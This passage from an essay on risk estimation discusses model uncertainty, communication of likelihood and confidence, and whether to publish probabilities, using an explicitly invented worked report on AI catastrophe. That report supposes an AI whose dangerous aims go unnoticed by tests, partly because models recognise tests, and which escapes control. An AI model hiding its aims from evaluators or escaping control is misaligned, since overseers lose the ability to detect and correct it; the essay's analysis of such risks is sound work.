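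The NRC's 2017 guidance treats uncertainty about parameters, models and completeness in separate steps. In all but the simplest grade of analysis, analysts need to give the most important inputs a mean and a probability distribution. For hazards outside the model, they can calculate a cautious upper limit. They must also check for errors that several inputs share, as when they use one estimate of valve reliability for ten similar valves. The industry's standard for these studies also requires peer review, which Lewis's group had found inadequate in 1975.

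### The chance that the model is wrong

Lewis's group described a way to combine rival models, which is to weight the answer from each by the probability that it is the right one. This works only if the list of models is complete. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with the possibility that the right model is missing. They argue that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that the full probability of a catastrophe X is

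P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound).

No model is exactly right, so "sound" here means accurate enough for the question. Suppose a chained model gives a 1.5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe. A reader thinks the model is 80 per cent likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 10 per cent if it is unsound. The total risk is then 0.015 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.032, or 3.2 per cent. More than half of that comes from the possibility that the model is unsound.

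Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with very small probabilities, for which the correction can be enormous. Suppose a safety report gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The total risk is then just over one in a million. Their main example was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A physicist who had worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no chain of human reasoning is anywhere near that reliable.

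Long chains have more places to go wrong. One safety analysis for an earlier collider used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculated that a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. Mistakes also happen between stages. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and the next was written for metric ones.

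For a model that gives a moderate probability, the correction matters only if the reader seriously doubts the model. It can also lower the total. If a model gives 60 per cent, and the reader again thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of being right and would otherwise say 10 per cent, the total is 50 per cent. That 80 per cent may be too high for a model that forecasts AI development, since the AI Futures Project replaced its 2025 timelines model within a year.

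### Is the last number just a guess?

One objection to the formula is that nobody knows the risk if the model is unsound. Ord and colleagues agree that this is the hardest term to estimate. Grossi's objection to a catch-all term for unknown survival stories also applies, because someone who doesn't know how the model is wrong has little basis for choosing a number. In the example, changing the last input from 10 to 1 per cent gives a total of 1.4 per cent, while changing it to 50 per cent gives 11.2 per cent.

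But leaving the term out also involves a guess. A reader who is 80 per cent confident in the model and still reports 1.5 per cent has assumed that the risk would also be 1.5 per cent if the model were wrong. That assumption might be right, but it needs as much justification as an assumption of 10 per cent.

One can also work backwards from an acceptable total risk, as Ord and colleagues did for the collider. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of disaster given a flawed argument then had to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no good argument for a figure that low. In the AI example, a regulator who would accept a total risk of 2 per cent can calculate that the last number must be no higher than 4 per cent. This method is useful because people can often judge whether a number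 is above or below a limit even when they cannot estimate the number itself.

A second, independent argument also helps, because it may hold where the first fails. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed old stars. An AI forecaster could compare a staged estimate with one made by a different method, though two estimates from the same person or survey are hardly independent.

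### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC separates how probable something is from how good the evidence is. It expresses probability on a likelihood scale, in which "very likely" means at least 90 per cent, "likely" at least 66 per cent, "unlikely" at most 33 per cent and "very unlikely" at most 10 per cent. It rates the evidence on a five-level confidence scale, from very low to very high, based on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads is only 50 per cent, but confidence in that figure is very high.

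Readers often misread the likelihood terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. The answers were much closer to 50 per cent than the official definitions, even when people could consult those definitions. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought the answers closer to the definitions. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same benefit in 24 countries.

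The words would be a poor choice for AI catastrophe in any case, because "very unlikely" covers both Carlsmith's original 5 per cent and the superforecasters' 1 per cent, and the difference could decide how much a government spends on prevention. The separate statement of confidence is more useful, because it lets a reader tell a judgement from a probability based on measurements. But the confidence label needs a numerical range beside it, because "4 per cent, low confidence" could mean a range of 3 to 5 per cent or one of 0.1 to 30 per cent.

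*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as some experts fear. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a single number, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly or not at all, while the verbal warning reduced it more.

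The experiments are good evidence for giving a range with official statistics, but weaker evidence for doing so with forecasts of catastrophe, because the ranges tested were narrow and described facts that someone could in principle check. Readers may react differently when the top of a range is a hundred times the bottom. Even so, the results give forecasters no reason to replace a range with a vague caution.

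### A worked report

The following report and its numbers are invented and simple enough to check by hand. A team estimates the probability that, before 2036, an AI system outside its developer's control will kill at least a million people. The estimate assumes that no treaty halts the development of advanced AI and that no war breaks out between major powers. It excludes attacks that people direct.

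For each stage, the team gives three possible probabilities, which it considers equally likely before it knows whether the earlier stages have happened. The last column shows what the total would be if research showed that the low or high value was correct.

| Stage | Low, middle, high | Main reason | What would change it | Total at low or high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer builds AI that can run long research and hacking operations alone | 70, 80, 90% | Rapid progress on long tasks | A year of stalled progress, or a clear success | 3.6% or 4.6% |
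| The AI has dangerous aims that tests miss | 10, 30, 50% | Models increasingly recognise tests | Audits that reliably find aims planted by researchers | 0.6% or 8.8% |
| It escapes control and kills a million people | 2, 10, 30% | No past cases, so judgement only | Realistic exercises in containing a capable system | 0.3% or 9.6% |

The team has high confidence in the first row, medium confidence in the second and low confidence in the third.

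It also treats the second and third stages as linked, because people who understand AI poorly are more likely both to miss dangerous aims and to lose control. It puts both stages at the same level (low, middle or high) in half of its simulated cases and draws them separately in the other half. The mean total is 4.1 per cent and the median is 2.4 per cent, and the cases range from 0.1 to 13.5 per cent. The mean would be 3.4 per cent if the stages were independent and 4.9 per cent if they were always at the same level.

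If the stages are independent, the third contributes about 73 per cent of the variance on a log scale, and the second contributes nearly all the rest. More research on when advanced AI will arrive would hardly narrow the result, but containment exercises could change it substantially. The last column accounts for the dependence between stages, so evidence that containment is easy also lowers the estimate for hidden aims.

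The calculation so far assumes that only one such system exists. An alternative model assumes that three developers each run one. Their training methods are similar, so dangerous aims appear in all three systems or in none, but each system has its own chance of escaping and killing a million people.

| Structure | Mean | Median | Lowest to highest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 4.1% | 2.4% | 0.1–13.5% |
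| Three systems | 9.5% | 5.8% | 0.4–30% |

Changing the structure more than doubles the mean, a larger effect than that of any assumption about dependence. The team expects one developer to be well ahead, so it gives the first structure a credence of 60 per cent and the second 40 per cent, which makes the weighted mean 6.3 per cent. If the team learned that several developers had reached the same level, it would give more weight to the second structure, and the weighted mean would rise.

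Finally, the team allows a 10 per cent chance that neither structure is sound. That 10 per cent covers only what the two structures leave out, because counting their known differences again would overstate the uncertainty. The team doesn't claim to know the risk in that case, so it tries values from 1 to 30 per cent, which give a total risk between 5.7 and 8.6 per cent. It publishes the result as "roughly 6 to 9 per cent, if no treaty or major war intervenes", with the date, the tables and the simulation code.

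The headline range of 6 to 9 per cent could still mislead, because it shows only how the average changes with one doubtful input. Individual cases in the two structures run from 0.1 to 30 per cent. The team should print both ranges and explain the difference, or readers will take the narrow one for the full uncertainty.

### Should anyone publish a number?

One argument against publishing numbers is that readers may separate them from their qualifications. Rasmussen's team filled volumes with qualifications, but the public and policymakers mostly read the executive summary, which did not adequately convey the uncertainty. Newspapers and magazines later dropped the conditions from estimates of famine after nuclear war. A lobbyist could accurately quote the invented report's figure of 0.1 per cent, and a campaigner its figure of 30 per cent.

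A decimal point can also make a guess look like a measurement. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.3 by 0.1 gives exactly 2.4 per cent, but nobody knows any of those inputs to two figures. Rounding to "2 or 3 per cent" helps a little, but readers still can't see that the third input is a judgement about something that has never happened. Lewis's group recommended that analysts with too little data state the limits of their knowledge and give at most upper and lower bounds. For AI, honest bounds may be so far apart that they rule out very little.

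The main argument for publishing an estimate is that governments and companies have to make decisions with or without one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against launching it in 1986 even though they had no large statistical trials. Risk managers routinely use imprecise and contested expert judgements, and the paper argues that they have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. A minister who approves a new AI system without seeing an estimate has still treated the risk as acceptable.

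Publishing the value for each stage, and the reasons for it, also makes disagreements easier to locate. Murray's team released its cyberattack figures partly so that critics could dispute particular ones, and readers of Carlsmith's report can see whether they disagree with him about alignment or about takeover. Most of this benefit is lost if an author publishes only the total, and all of it is lost if the author writes only that the risk is "serious".

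The argument for publishing the total is weaker when a regulator wants to use it to decide whether a developer passes. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare developers' risk estimates with limits set in advance. A developer whose estimate ran from 0.1 to 30 per cent could pass or fail almost any limit, depending on which structure and average it chose to report. The regulator would have to specify both beforehand and have outsiders check the inputs. Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with fixed safety requirements, which a plant or an aircraft has to meet whatever its calculated risk.

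On balance, forecasters should publish staged estimates of AI catastrophe, but readers should use them mainly to compare stages and decide what to investigate next. The 1975 reactor study was useful for both purposes even though its total was unreliable. Selective quotation is a problem, but authors can reduce it by putting the condition and the full range in the same sentence as the number. In the invented report, that sentence would be: "If no treaty or major war intervenes, we put the risk at roughly 6 to 9 per cent on average, but our models allow anything from 0.1 to 30 per cent."
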